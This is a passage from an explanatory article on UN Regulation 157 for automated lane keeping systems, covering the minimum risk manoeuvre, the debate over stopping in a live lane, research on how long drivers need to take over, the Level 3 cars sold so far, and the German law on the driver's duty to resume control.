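The car must not then change automatically to any function that continuously steers it or controls its speed, such as lane-keeping assistance or cruise control. This is probably because the driver could mistake one mode for the other, since Level 2 assistance would feel much the same but require the driver to watch the road again. A driver who missed the change might go back to their phone, leaving nobody to notice what the assistance overlooked. If the car stops steering itself, the change is hard to miss. The ban covers only automatic changes, so the driver can switch on assistance afterwards.

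When the ALKS switches off, the driver loses help just when they may need it most. The regulation therefore lets a corrective steering function stay on and fade out gradually, to get the driver used to steering again. Emergency braking, stability control and other systems that act when a collision is imminent must not switch off with the ALKS. Huysamen and colleagues proposed that the car also continue to monitor and support the driver after the takeover until the driver has full control and has regained awareness of the situation. Regulation 157 doesn't require this, so its checks on the driver end when the system switches off.

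## The minimum risk manoeuvre

If the driver does not take over, the minimum risk manoeuvre stops the car so that it does not drive on into a situation the system cannot handle. But a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard to the traffic behind, so it matters where the car stops. Under the original Regulation 157, it stopped in its own lane, which British insurers considered unacceptable. The 01 series of amendments requires systems that drive at higher speeds to be able to change lanes before stopping.

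### From the first braking to standstill

Paragraph 5.5 of UN Regulation 157 governs the minimum risk manoeuvre. The manoeuvre starts after an unanswered transition demand or a severe failure, and only the driver can then prevent the stop, by taking over. The system cannot cancel it even if conditions improve. For example, if heavy rain caused the demand and the rain ends while the car is slowing down, the car must still come to a standstill unless the driver takes over.

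The hazard lights come on as the manoeuvre begins. The system may exceed the usual braking limit of 4 m/s² for a very short time, for example to jolt the driver into responding, or after a severe failure. There is no lower limit, so a manufacturer can choose gentler braking to give following drivers more time.

The system must also choose a target stop area. The regulation's examples are an emergency lane, the hard shoulder, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane of traffic and the car's own lane. The choice must offer "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances", including the traffic, the weather and any failures. The regulation sets no fixed ranking. An empty hard shoulder is usually the best place, but a car in the fast lane of a busy motorway may be safer stopping where it is than crossing two lanes to reach the shoulder. A car that cannot change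 lanes stops in its own lane or, if the markings are not visible, follows a suitable path that takes account of the traffic and the road.

Once the car is stationary, the system switches off. The hazard lights stay on until someone turns them off, and the car must not move again without manual input. The driver can then drive away but cannot use the ALKS again until they have switched the car off and back on. This mild sanction applies even if the driver takes over before the car has stopped.

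### The objections to stopping in lane

The original United Nations text required the car to slow down and stop inside its lane, and the paragraph on lane changes was only a placeholder. The 60 km/h limit made this rule easier to defend, because a system that works only in slow traffic will usually stop among other slow vehicles. But a traffic jam can clear while the car is stopped, and the next vehicles may arrive much faster.

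A call for evidence from Britain's Department for Transport, *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2020), acknowledged that stopping in lane could cause congestion and increase the risk of a collision. This was hard to reconcile with the department's proposal that a self-driving vehicle must avoid putting itself in a position where it would cause a collision. Stopping on a motorway carriageway was also an offence, with exceptions for breakdowns, illness and other emergencies. The department proposed a further exception for unexpected stops by an ALKS, and asked whether to allow the system at up to 70 mph (112 km/h).

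Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety research centre, and the Association of British Insurers responded that the plan would put lives at risk. Thatcham Research's *Government urged to revise Automated Lane Keeping System plans* (2020) gives the example of the red X that marks a closed motorway lane. A system that missed the sign would drive on illegally, and one that recognised the sign could only stop beneath it, creating another hazard. Cars driving in closed lanes caused 70 accidents in 2019. In another scenario, a pedestrian steps out from a broken-down vehicle, and the ALKS cannot move into the next lane as a human driver might.

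These objections were stronger against the 70 mph proposal than against the system the UN had approved, which could not exceed 60 km/h. The red X scenario also leaves out the transition demand, which gives the driver a chance to leave the closed lane before the car stops, though the objection still holds if the driver fails to respond.

The government's reply, the Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2021), summarises 186 responses. Many respondents felt that a car unable to change lanes did not meet the standard of a competent and careful driver. Nine of the twelve insurers that responded opposed use at up to 70 mph. Manufacturers generally considered the proposed tests adequate. They supported higher speeds, but wanted the UN to set the requirements.

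The department defended the manoeuvre as a last resort and expected unanswered demands to be rare, happening only when the driver was incapacitated. That seems optimistic, since drivers may be asleep or wearing headphones. The department also argued that a car is no longer "driving itself" once a transition demand has timed out, so responsibility for driving returns to the driver. This may answer the legal objection, but it does not reduce the danger to the vehicles behind.

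It dropped the proposed exception to the stopping offence because it concluded that exempting the driver would also exempt the automated car from the rule. It still thought it unfair to prosecute a driver for an unjustified stop they had no control over, and left the problem to future legislation.

The insurers were not satisfied. On the day of the government's announcement, Thatcham Research's *Government urged to take caution in paving the way for automated driving* (2021) set out four "non-negotiable" criteria for calling an ALKS automated. The car had to be able to find a "safe harbour" at the side of the road instead of stopping in a lane open to traffic. It also had to be able, and legally allowed, to change lanes safely to avoid an incident. The other criteria concerned road signs and access to data.

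### What the 2022 amendment settled

Work on an alternative had already begun at the UN. In September 2020 Germany proposed raising the speed limit to 130 km/h and allowing lane changes, while the United Kingdom was drafting rules for lane changes during the minimum risk manoeuvre. According to the minutes at GlobalAutoRegs, most of the European delegations, China and South Korea were broadly supportive. Switzerland opposed the higher speed because it was revising its traffic rules on the assumption of a 60 km/h limit. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the German proposals.

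The following February, the American delegate distinguished lane changes in an emergency from those made for convenience, which he thought belonged in another working group. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the French delegate pointed out that the group had not discussed tyres, whose performance can change when an owner replaces them or fits winter ones. Industry took part in the detailed drafting, and the United Nations papers for 2021 include a joint proposal by OICA and CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, on lane changes and hazard lights during the manoeuvre. The World Forum adopted the amendments in June 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

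| | Original text (2021) | 01 series (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Lane change during the manoeuvre | Not provided for | Required capability for systems designed for more than 60 km/h |
| Where the car stops | In its lane | In the target stop area that minimises risk |

The requirement depends on the maximum speed the manufacturer specifies, not on how fast the car is going at the time. A 130 km/h system must be able to change lanes even if it is in a traffic jam. A system limited to 60 km/h may still lack this ability and stop in its lane.

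The amendment therefore gave the insurers only part of what they wanted. Fast systems must be able to look for a safer place to stop, but the car's own lane is still a permitted target stop area. If the shoulder is blocked or traffic leaves no safe gap, a car travelling at 130 km/h may still stop in a live lane. In November 2023 the law firm Kennedys (2023) noted that it had earlier objected to in-lane stops on the grounds that a human driver would have to seek a safe harbour if possible.

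### Changing lanes on the way to a stop

The car may change lanes during the manoeuvre only if this minimises the risk to its occupants and other road users. Its front, side and rear sensors must be working, and the target lane must have enough free space or be about to have it. Where appropriate, it must first slow down to reduce the risk, for example by matching the speed of the traffic it is about to join.

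The car normally must not begin the lane change procedure in the first three seconds of the manoeuvre. The regulation gives no reason, but the wait allows other drivers to notice the hazard lights and gives the driver another chance to take over. The car may begin the procedure earlier if the hard shoulder is about to end, if a failure makes it necessary, or if the change is no more critical than an ordinary one.

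During a lane change, the car uses its indicator instead of the hazard lights, which would hide the direction it is moving. The hazard lights come back on afterwards. The car may cross several lanes, but following traffic must be able to recognise each change as a separate manoeuvre. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop on the lane marking.

The hardest part is judging the gap to a faster vehicle in the target lane. Unless national traffic rules are more specific, the system must aim not to make that vehicle brake at more than 3.7 m/s². Let *v* be the speed of the ALKS car and *d* the difference in speed, both in metres per second. *A* is the permitted braking, *B* the delay before the other driver brakes, and *C* the time gap that must remain between the cars. At the moment when the first front wheel crosses the lane marking, the necessary gap is:

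gap = *dB* + *d*²/(2*A*) + *vC*

Suppose the ALKS car was travelling at 130 km/h and braked at 4 m/s² during the three-second wait, slowing to 87 km/h (24.1 m/s). It is about to move into a slower lane, in which another car is approaching at 130 km/h, 12 m/s faster. The sensors have detected the full width of the approaching car for at least a second while the ALKS car was moving towards the marking, so *B* is 0.4 seconds. Because the move is towards slower traffic, *C* is 0.5 seconds.

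The other car closes in by 4.8 m before it starts to brake, and by another 19.5 m while braking to 87 km/h. The remaining half-second gap is 12.1 m. These distances add up to about 36 m, assuming the ALKS car holds its speed during the lane change. An ordinary lane change needs much more room.

| | Ordinary lane change | Lane change during the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Braking imposed on the approaching vehicle | 3.0 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² |
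| Time gap that must remain | 1.0 s | 0.5 s towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder, otherwise 1.0 s |
| Minimum gap to a following vehicle that is no faster | 1.0 s | 0.7 s |
| Gap needed in the example | 53 m | 36 m |

During the minimum risk manoeuvre, the system only has to aim to stay within the limit, whereas in an ordinary lane change it must not exceed it.

Slowing down can make a lane change harder. The ALKS car would need a gap of only 25 m if it stayed at 130 km/h, the same speed as the other car, but about 83 m at 50 km/h. A system that brakes before looking for a gap could therefore fail to reach the shoulder. This is a good reason to match the speed of the next lane and to allow exceptions to the three-second wait.

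If the sensors detect no approaching vehicle, the system must assume that one is just beyond their range. In a regular lane, the assumed speed is 30 km/h above the speed limit, capped at 160 km/h. On the hard shoulder, it is 80 km/h or 40 km/h more than the ALKS car's own speed, whichever is lower. This makes it easier for the car to enter the shoulder.

Road tests of driver assistance give some idea of the effect on following traffic. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) compared the gaps that assisted cars accepted with the critical distance in Regulation 171, and recorded how a safety driver in the target lane reacted. The driver had to brake hard in only one case, but even gentle braking disturbed traffic flow. None of these cars was coming to a stop. During a minimum risk manoeuvre, an ALKS may accept smaller gaps than in an ordinary lane change and then continues to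 slow down, so following drivers will probably have to brake more often.

### Crashes with stopped vehicles

The available crash figures cover stopped vehicles in general, not automatic stops specifically. England's "all-lane-running" motorways are a useful comparison because they have no permanent hard shoulder. According to The Independent, crashes involving a stopped vehicle on these roads killed or seriously injured an average of nine people a year between 2016 and 2020, or 0.19 people per hundred million vehicle miles.

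For 2017 to 2021, Auto Express' *Smart motorways are safer unless your car breaks down* gives a rate of 0.21 on all-lane-running motorways, 0.10 on conventional ones, and 0.07 on those with variable speed limits and a hard shoulder. (The article states the rates per billion miles, but they make sense only in The Independent's unit.) The rate of such casualties is thus at least twice as high on the motorways without a hard shoulder.

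Even so, these crashes are rare. For comparison, National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways, puts the rate of deaths and serious injuries from all motorway crashes in 2024 at 1.29 in its *Road Safety Performance Overview 2024*. Stopped vehicles were involved in about 4% of motorway collisions between 2018 and 2022, according to Traffic Technology Today's *England's National Highways completes key safety upgrades*. The road regulator ORR reports that smart motorways, which include all-lane-running roads, had lower overall rates of death and serious injury than conventional ones, despite the greater risk of hitting a stopped vehicle in a live lane where there is no permanent hard shoulder.

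The figures support the insurers' preference for stopping at the roadside, but they measure casualties per mile driven by all traffic, not the risk of a single stop. Most cars never stop in a live lane, so while few cars have an ALKS, the manoeuvre could be very dangerous each time and still hardly affect the national rate.

The lane changes allowed by the 2022 amendment are less useful on a motorway without a hard shoulder, where the car may have to stop in the slowest lane unless it can reach an emergency area. National Highways' *Sunday Telegraph on stopped vehicles* describes a £900 million programme of safety improvements that includes more emergency stopping places and technology to detect stopped vehicles.

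### After the stop

The manoeuvre ends in what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress in *Automated vehicles* that this is only the least risky state available and may not be safe. They consider stopping in a motorway lane usually unsafe and stopping on the hard shoulder usually the best option, though changing traffic can make even the shoulder dangerous. They base these judgements on reasoning and do not measure the risks.

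Kröger and Brettin studied private cars that a remote operator can help after a stop. The operator could reduce the danger by moving the car to a better place, but a faulty car might swerve into a faster lane, or the connection might fail halfway. The move could also surprise other drivers who expect the car to stay where it is. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive itself at all where its automatic stop would leave it in an unacceptable position. For an ALKS, that could rule out many stretches of road without a hard shoulder. Regulation 157 contains no such restriction.

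It does not require a remote operator either. After the stop, an ALKS depends on the person in the driver's seat, who may have just failed to respond. If the government is right that this will happen only to incapacitated drivers, nobody in the car may be able to move it. Paragraph 5.5 also does not require the car to call for help. Some respondents to the British consultation suggested that a car that is stationary for too long should activate eCall, the automatic emergency call system.

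### When the failure also disables the stop

The manoeuvre needs sensors, computing, brakes, steering and power, any of which may have failed. Some failures only limit where the car can stop. For example, a car that loses its rear sensors can no longer change lanes safely, but it can still brake in its own lane.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings cannot be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end well. A car that brakes without this analysis may stop in a tunnel or just beyond a bend.

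Regulation 157 leaves open how much must still work after a severe failure. That depends largely on which backup systems the manufacturer builds in and how critically the technical service examines them.

Kröger and Brettin explored this problem in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts. They used yes-or-no questions to trace what might happen after each of five causes of a stop, including a failure of the internal power supply. In most cases the car could begin the manoeuvre and reach a standstill. In some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or outside its design limits. The sessions produced no probabilities, but they showed that the outcome depends heavily on backups for critical parts such as the power supply.

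A second copy of a component is not always enough, because the same fault can disable both. Kröger and Brettin point to nuclear power stations, where operators have learned to use emergency diesel generators of different designs. A car could similarly combine different types of sensor, or run different algorithms that check each other, though this adds cost and complexity.

If the backups also fail, only the driver is left to control the car. But a severe vehicle failure is by definition one that would also affect manual driving, so someone who was reading a moment earlier may have to take over a car with a burst tyre or failing brakes, without the usual ten seconds to prepare.

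## How long people need to take over

Whether ten seconds is enough depends on what the driver has to achieve by then. In a takeover, the driver looks up at the road, puts their hands on the wheel, and then deliberately steers or brakes. Researchers usually define takeover time as the interval from the request to that first deliberate input. Drivers may not understand the surrounding traffic or control the car steadily until well after they have started to drive, and both are harder to measure.

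### Five or seven seconds' notice

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a moving driving simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while they did a distracting visual task on either a hand-held tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes on average, the car in front swerved aside to reveal an accident blocking the lane, and the system requested a takeover with a tone and a symbol. Half the participants had five seconds before reaching the accident, and the others had seven. A further 17 employees met the same accident while driving manually.

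After exclusions, such as four people who had noticed the accident early, the researchers analysed 28 takeovers and 13 manual drives.

| | 5 seconds' notice | 7 seconds' notice |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Peak acceleration after a takeover (average) | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving (average) | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

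Drivers complete the earlier stages even sooner. Gold and Bengler reported in 2014 that, for the same two notice periods, drivers looked at the road after 0.7 and 0.9 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.5 and 1.8 seconds.

Drivers with seven seconds spent about half of the extra time deciding and the rest carrying out the manoeuvre. Even so, they braked and swerved about three times as hard as the manual drivers. Most of those who changed lanes looked in the side mirror, but only a minority checked the blind spot. The experiment kept the middle lane empty, and Gold and colleagues point out that a car in the blind spot could have led to a crash. In the five-second group, three drivers made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

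The groups were small, with only five manual drivers in the five-second comparison. An ALKS must also handle this scenario itself, so the results are more relevant to a driver who looks up at a transition demand, sees something alarming and grabs the wheel, or who has to take over after a severe failure. Such a driver can react very quickly and still drive badly. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), on requests that combine smells and sounds, also warns that fast responses can come with small safety margins, abrupt braking and large sideways movements.

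### Steady control

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied what happens once the driver is in control. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers, aged 28 to 67, on a simulated motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h) in the University of Leeds simulator. In one drive, the system switched off after every six minutes of automated driving. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. In both cases the driver had to steer immediately, without the advance notice that a transition demand gives.

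The drivers made few steering corrections for the first ten seconds, then a great many, and the car wandered more in its lane. Their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time a car at 70 mph has travelled more than a kilometre. Drivers who had been looking away took 15 to 20 seconds to refocus on the road, and their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. Their gaze was steadier when the system switched off at regular intervals, which suggests that it helps drivers to know roughly when they will have to take over.

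Merat and colleagues suggest that about 40 seconds might count as a "comfortable transition time", a term from American guidelines of the time. This does not necessarily justify a 40-second transition demand, because some of the delay came from the lack of warning, and an ALKS would still be steering during a demand. Drivers probably have to make the rest of the adjustment after they take over, since they can hardly get used to steering again while the system steers for them. For that adjustment, help after the takeover, such as corrective steering that gradually fades out, seems more useful than a longer wait beforehand.

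### Takeovers without time pressure

Most takeovers from an ALKS should be less urgent than one caused by an accident in the lane ahead. In an experiment published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied takeovers more like those at a planned motorway exit. The thesis *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* describes the experiment in detail. Twenty-six people aged 20 to 52 sat in a simulator that drove itself at 70 mph in moderate traffic. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a spoken message and a symbol prompted them either to take over or to hand control back. Eriksson and Stanton told them to comply only when they felt safe, and nothing happened if they waited.

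| | No other task | Reading a magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Median takeover time | 4.6 s | 6.1 s |
| Fastest | 2.0 s | 3.2 s |
| Slowest | 25.8 s | 21.0 s |

The driver who took longest to take over was not reading. These times reflect when drivers chose to take over as well as how quickly they could, because they had no reason to hurry. Someone who waited 25 seconds for a calm moment would presumably have been faster if the car had jolted them after four seconds and warned that it would stop after ten.

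Eriksson and Stanton were concerned that designers would apply notice periods from emergency experiments to ordinary takeovers. In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warns that about seven seconds' notice could make drivers swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly. Such manoeuvres are acceptable to avoid a crash, but they endanger other road users when the car is merely approaching an exit.

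People also tend to take longer when they have more notice. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* cites an experiment by Payre and colleagues in which drivers took 4.3 seconds on average when they had two seconds' notice, so a typical driver missed the deadline. With 30 seconds' notice, the same drivers took 8.7 seconds on one occasion and 6.8 on another. In a study by Politis and colleagues, drivers given a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average.

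This makes it hard to derive a legal minimum from measured takeover times. Drivers who average three seconds in an emergency may not be comfortable with so little time, and those who average 20 seconds during a long countdown may not need that long.

### The average and the slowest drivers

The largest collection of results is the meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Its 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

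More than half of the average takeover times come from urgent situations, in which a collision was at most eight seconds away or the researchers had told participants to react as fast as possible. The mean was 2.25 seconds in these situations, 3.03 seconds in the middle category, which includes notice periods of between 8 and 15 seconds, and 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency. A typical driver given ten seconds' notice should therefore start driving with several seconds to spare.

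However, the typical driver is a poor basis for a safety rule, because most drivers have similar takeover times but a few are much slower. Zhang and colleagues stress that these outliers, not the mean, determine the risk of collision. They found that the mean and spread of takeover times were strongly correlated (r = 0.82), so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to produce more very slow ones. But the averages do not show how many drivers exceed a given limit, and they leave out participants who never responded, which happened in some experiments.

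The typical takeover times in Eriksson and Stanton's results are a poor guide to the slowest ones. Reaction times often follow a lognormal curve, a bell curve stretched to the right. In a rough calculation, fitting such a curve to the median and middle half of the published times for reading drivers puts about 4% of takeovers above ten seconds. A curve fitted in the same way to drivers without a task makes a takeover of 25.8 seconds practically impossible, but one occurred among roughly 300, so very slow takeovers are evidently more common than the curve predicts.

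Even a small percentage of unanswered transition demands matters, because a rule applies to every car. If 100,000 cars each issued one demand a day and 1% went unanswered for ten seconds, there could be 1,000 automatic stops a day, some of them in live lanes. At 0.1%, there could still be 100. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* notes that designers often try to accommodate everyone between the 5th and 95th percentiles. A waiting time that suited 95% of takeovers would leave one transition demand in twenty unanswered.

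An experiment with 30 participants cannot measure a rate of one in a thousand. Zhang and colleagues therefore write that their meta-analysis is unsuitable for estimating crash likelihood or proposing a safe notice period. They ask researchers to publish the time of every takeover so that others can examine the slowest ones.

### Phones, sleep and age

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which is better evidence of cause and effect than comparing separate experiments.

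| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a hand-held device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert without a task | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| Visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
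| Request with sound, compared with a visual request | 1.41 s faster |

Drivers take much longer to take over when they are holding a device, probably because they have to put it down. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. The size of the delay is less certain. In a statistical model that allows for other differences between the studies, holding a device adds only about 0.6 seconds to an urgent takeover, and Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between a hand-held tablet and a console screen.

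Zhang and colleagues recommend against allowing drivers to use hand-held devices if urgent takeovers are possible, and suggest mounted displays as a safer alternative. Regulation 157 follows this advice only in part, because blanking the display doesn't stop the driver from using a hand-held phone.

The evidence on sleep is much weaker. The figure of 1.19 seconds is for closed eyes, not sleep, and rests on five studies at most. It is probably a considerable underestimate for a sleeping driver, who has to wake up first and may then be groggy for minutes. In the RAC Foundation's *Taking back control* (2019), its director, Steve Gooding, expected drivers to need plenty of warning just to close a laptop, and "still more time to wake from slumber". This matters for an ALKS because the availability checks do not rule out that a driver is asleep when the demand comes.

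Age seems to matter less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect in six comparisons, including one between groups with average ages of 20 and 70. Results vary between individual experiments. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites one experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.3 seconds and younger ones 3.6, and another that found no significant difference.

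One explanation is that older people react more slowly but are more cautious, so they take over promptly even when they could wait. They may also become less absorbed in other activities. But volunteers for simulator experiments are probably healthier than older drivers in general, and Zhang and colleagues call for studies of people over 80. *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes simulator tests in Toronto that did include older adults with cognitive impairment.

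Older drivers may also prefer longer notice even if they can manage with less. Liang and colleagues report that older participants in an experiment by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15.

### Ten seconds against the recommended times

Liang and colleagues list recommended notice periods ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice in experiments. Wan and Wu tested periods from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 an acceptable compromise between safety and efficiency. Wu and colleagues tested 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds at 60 km/h and recommended 15, even though the average time drivers needed to take over never exceeded about 3.5 seconds.

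The recommendations are much longer than the takeover times because a driver who has just started to steer still has to deal with whatever lies ahead. Liang and colleagues call this additional time the takeover buffer:

notice period = takeover time + takeover buffer

In the studies compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the recommendations implied a buffer of 6.00 seconds, for a total of about 8.7 seconds. By this measure, ten seconds is adequate for an average driver, but a driver who needs eight seconds to take over would have only two seconds left.

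The comparison is somewhat unfair to Regulation 157, however. In most of these experiments, the notice period ends when the car reaches an obstacle or the system stops working. An ALKS starts an automatic stop after its ten seconds' notice, and the driver can still take over while the car is braking. A driver at 130 km/h who responds after 12 seconds takes over a car that has slowed to about 100 km/h, assuming it brakes at 4 m/s². That is unpleasant and a risk to the traffic behind, but much better than hitting a crashed vehicle because the driver responded two seconds too late.

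For a planned exit, ten seconds is probably enough for most awake drivers to put down what they are holding, look around and start driving. It may not be enough for them to understand busy traffic, and the Leeds results suggest that their steering will often be unsteady at first.

If all drivers get more notice, some may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve as the notice period grows beyond the time drivers need to take over, but get worse again if it becomes unnecessarily long.

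They therefore propose an adaptive notice period, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need and adds a buffer. A driver with both hands on a phone in dense traffic would get an earlier request than one watching an empty road. Regulation 157 would allow this, because ten seconds is only a minimum. Predicting the time needed is difficult. According to Liang and colleagues, sensors in the steering wheel and pedals are a well-tested way to estimate physical readiness, but methods that track the driver's gaze or mental state are still developing. The car also has to identify the need for a takeover early enough, which is easier for an exit on the map than for a load falling from a truck.

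### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all the studies in the meta-analysis used simulators, and only five used a real car. Participants in a simulator are in no danger, so they may feel less urgency to respond. Zhang and colleagues regard the direction of the effects as more reliable than the exact times. If phones slow people down in a simulator, they probably do so on the road too, though not necessarily by the same 1.33 seconds. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* supports this view, reporting that takeovers in the Southampton simulator resembled those in a real car on public roads in relative terms.

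A bigger problem is that participants know a request is coming. In most of the studies they took over more than once, and the second takeover was about one second faster than the first. An owner who has watched films in traffic jams for months without being asked to take over may be much less prepared. Gold and colleagues limited this problem by testing each person only once, but they still explained and demonstrated the request beforehand.

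Recent experiments have the same weakness. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants in a Delft simulator took over nine times, each time with seven seconds' notice and at most a minute after the system had started driving. The researchers had told them to drop their memory task promptly. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over, saw a countdown, and took over by pressing a red button. In *Highly automated driving*, participants completed a training drive and then had eight seconds to take over, sometimes while reading a text on a side screen.

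None of these set-ups reproduces the escalating demand in Regulation 157 and the automatic stop that follows it. The escalation should prompt some of the slowest drivers to respond sooner, so tests that used only a couple of beeps may overstate how long drivers take. But a driver who knows that the car will stop itself may feel less need to respond.

The activities are often artificial too. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024), a study of texting before a takeover, acknowledges that its participants were mostly young students who drove briefly on a straight, empty road. People who have been texting for an hour may behave differently.

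Some takeover times recorded in real cars are much shorter, but they are not a good guide to how long customers need. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers. Google's average of 0.84 seconds, from 272 events on public roads, came from professional test drivers whose job was to supervise the car. Because these drivers were trained and watchful, their times don't show how quickly a customer watching a film could take over.

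*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes other road tests, in which two cars reached the limits of their steering systems. On average, one requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane and the other 0.47 seconds before. Hardly anyone could respond in that time, even with their hands on the wheel. A car that regularly gave so little warning could not meet Regulation 157, but the tests show why a rule on takeovers needs a minimum time.

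### The systems on the road

Researchers could answer many of these questions from customers' experience, but very few customers have driven a Level 3 car. Three manufacturers have put Level 3 systems on the market.

Honda was the first carmaker to offer such a system when it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan with Traffic Jam Pilot in March 2021. Japan had approved the system before Regulation 157 took effect. It worked only in slow motorway traffic, and Honda has since stopped making the Legend.

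Mercedes-Benz followed with Drive Pilot for the S-Class and the electric EQS. Mercedes later raised the system's original limit of 60 km/h to 95 km/h in Germany, but told Carscoops that the limit remained at 60 km/h in the United States pending further approval. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that the system reached American customers in late 2023.

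BMW announced Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series in *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (BMW Group, 2023). Customers in Germany could use it at up to 60 km/h, including in the dark. According to BMWBlog, it cost €5,110 and did not work in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C.

| System | Cars | Highest speed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Legend (Japan) | 50 km/h | Car no longer in production |
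| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | S-Class, EQS | 95 km/h in Germany, 60 km/h in the US | Not offered in the revised S-Class |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 7 Series (Germany) | 60 km/h | Not offered in the revised 7 Series |

As reported, both German manufacturers have withdrawn their systems. Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that the revised S-Class would have a Level 2 system in the United States instead, and heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that the company has also backed away from Level 3 in Germany. The trade site EVMagz expected the updated EQS to lose Drive Pilot later in 2026. BMW confirmed in March 2026 that the revised 7 Series would not have Personal Pilot L3, according to BMWBlog. If the EQS has now lost Drive Pilot, nobody can order a new car with Level 3 in Germany, although owners of older cars still have it.

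The reported reasons for the withdrawal are commercial. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) describes the technology as expensive and usable in only a few situations, and BMWBlog mentions weak demand. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* adds changes among suppliers. None of these reports attributes the withdrawal to crashes or failed takeovers, so it is not evidence that the handoff was unsafe. It may reflect the limited value of a system that lets people read only in slow traffic and good weather.

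Neither company appears to have published how many customers bought or used its system. The numbers must be small, because both systems were expensive options on luxury cars. Consumer Reports puts annual sales of the S-Class at about 6,500, apparently in the United States, and only some of those cars would have had Drive Pilot.

There also seem to be no public figures on how quickly customers took over, how many demands went unanswered, or how many crashes occurred during a handoff. The cars' recorders log much of the data researchers would need, but Regulation 157 doesn't require manufacturers to publish it as statistics. One of the few public documents about cars in use is a notice to dealers from Mercedes-Benz USA (2025). It announces a software update that makes Drive Pilot available in more situations, including certain construction zones, but contains no takeover times.

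The lack of known crashes is only weakly reassuring. It would take about 30,000 consecutive takeover demands, all answered, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 goes unanswered. The cars have also driven at no more than 95 km/h, and mostly at 60 km/h or less, so ordinary customers have not yet had to take over within ten seconds at 130 km/h. That may change, since Mercedes told WardsAuto that it is developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 130 km/h (81 mph).

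## The driver's duty to take over in German law

Sections 1a and 1b of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG) allow drivers to look away from the road while an automated system is driving, but require them to resume control without undue delay when necessary. Both sections took effect on 21 June 2017. Until shortly before then, using a Level 3 system was unlawful or at least problematic, according to a 2018 paper by the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament.

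### Permission to look away

Section 1a of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909, as amended) permits the use of a "highly or fully automated driving function" as long as the driver uses it as intended. The term covers only Level 3, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), and a government bill from early 2026 would shorten it to "automated".

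Anyone who activates the function and uses it to control the car remains the driver, even if they are not steering. Without this rule, someone reading at the wheel could argue that a driver's duties no longer applied to them.

Section 1b allows the driver to turn away from both the traffic and the controls. In return, the driver must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive, so that they can take over at any time. They must do so without undue delay if

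- the system requests it, or
- they recognise, or obvious circumstances mean they must recognise, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer hold.

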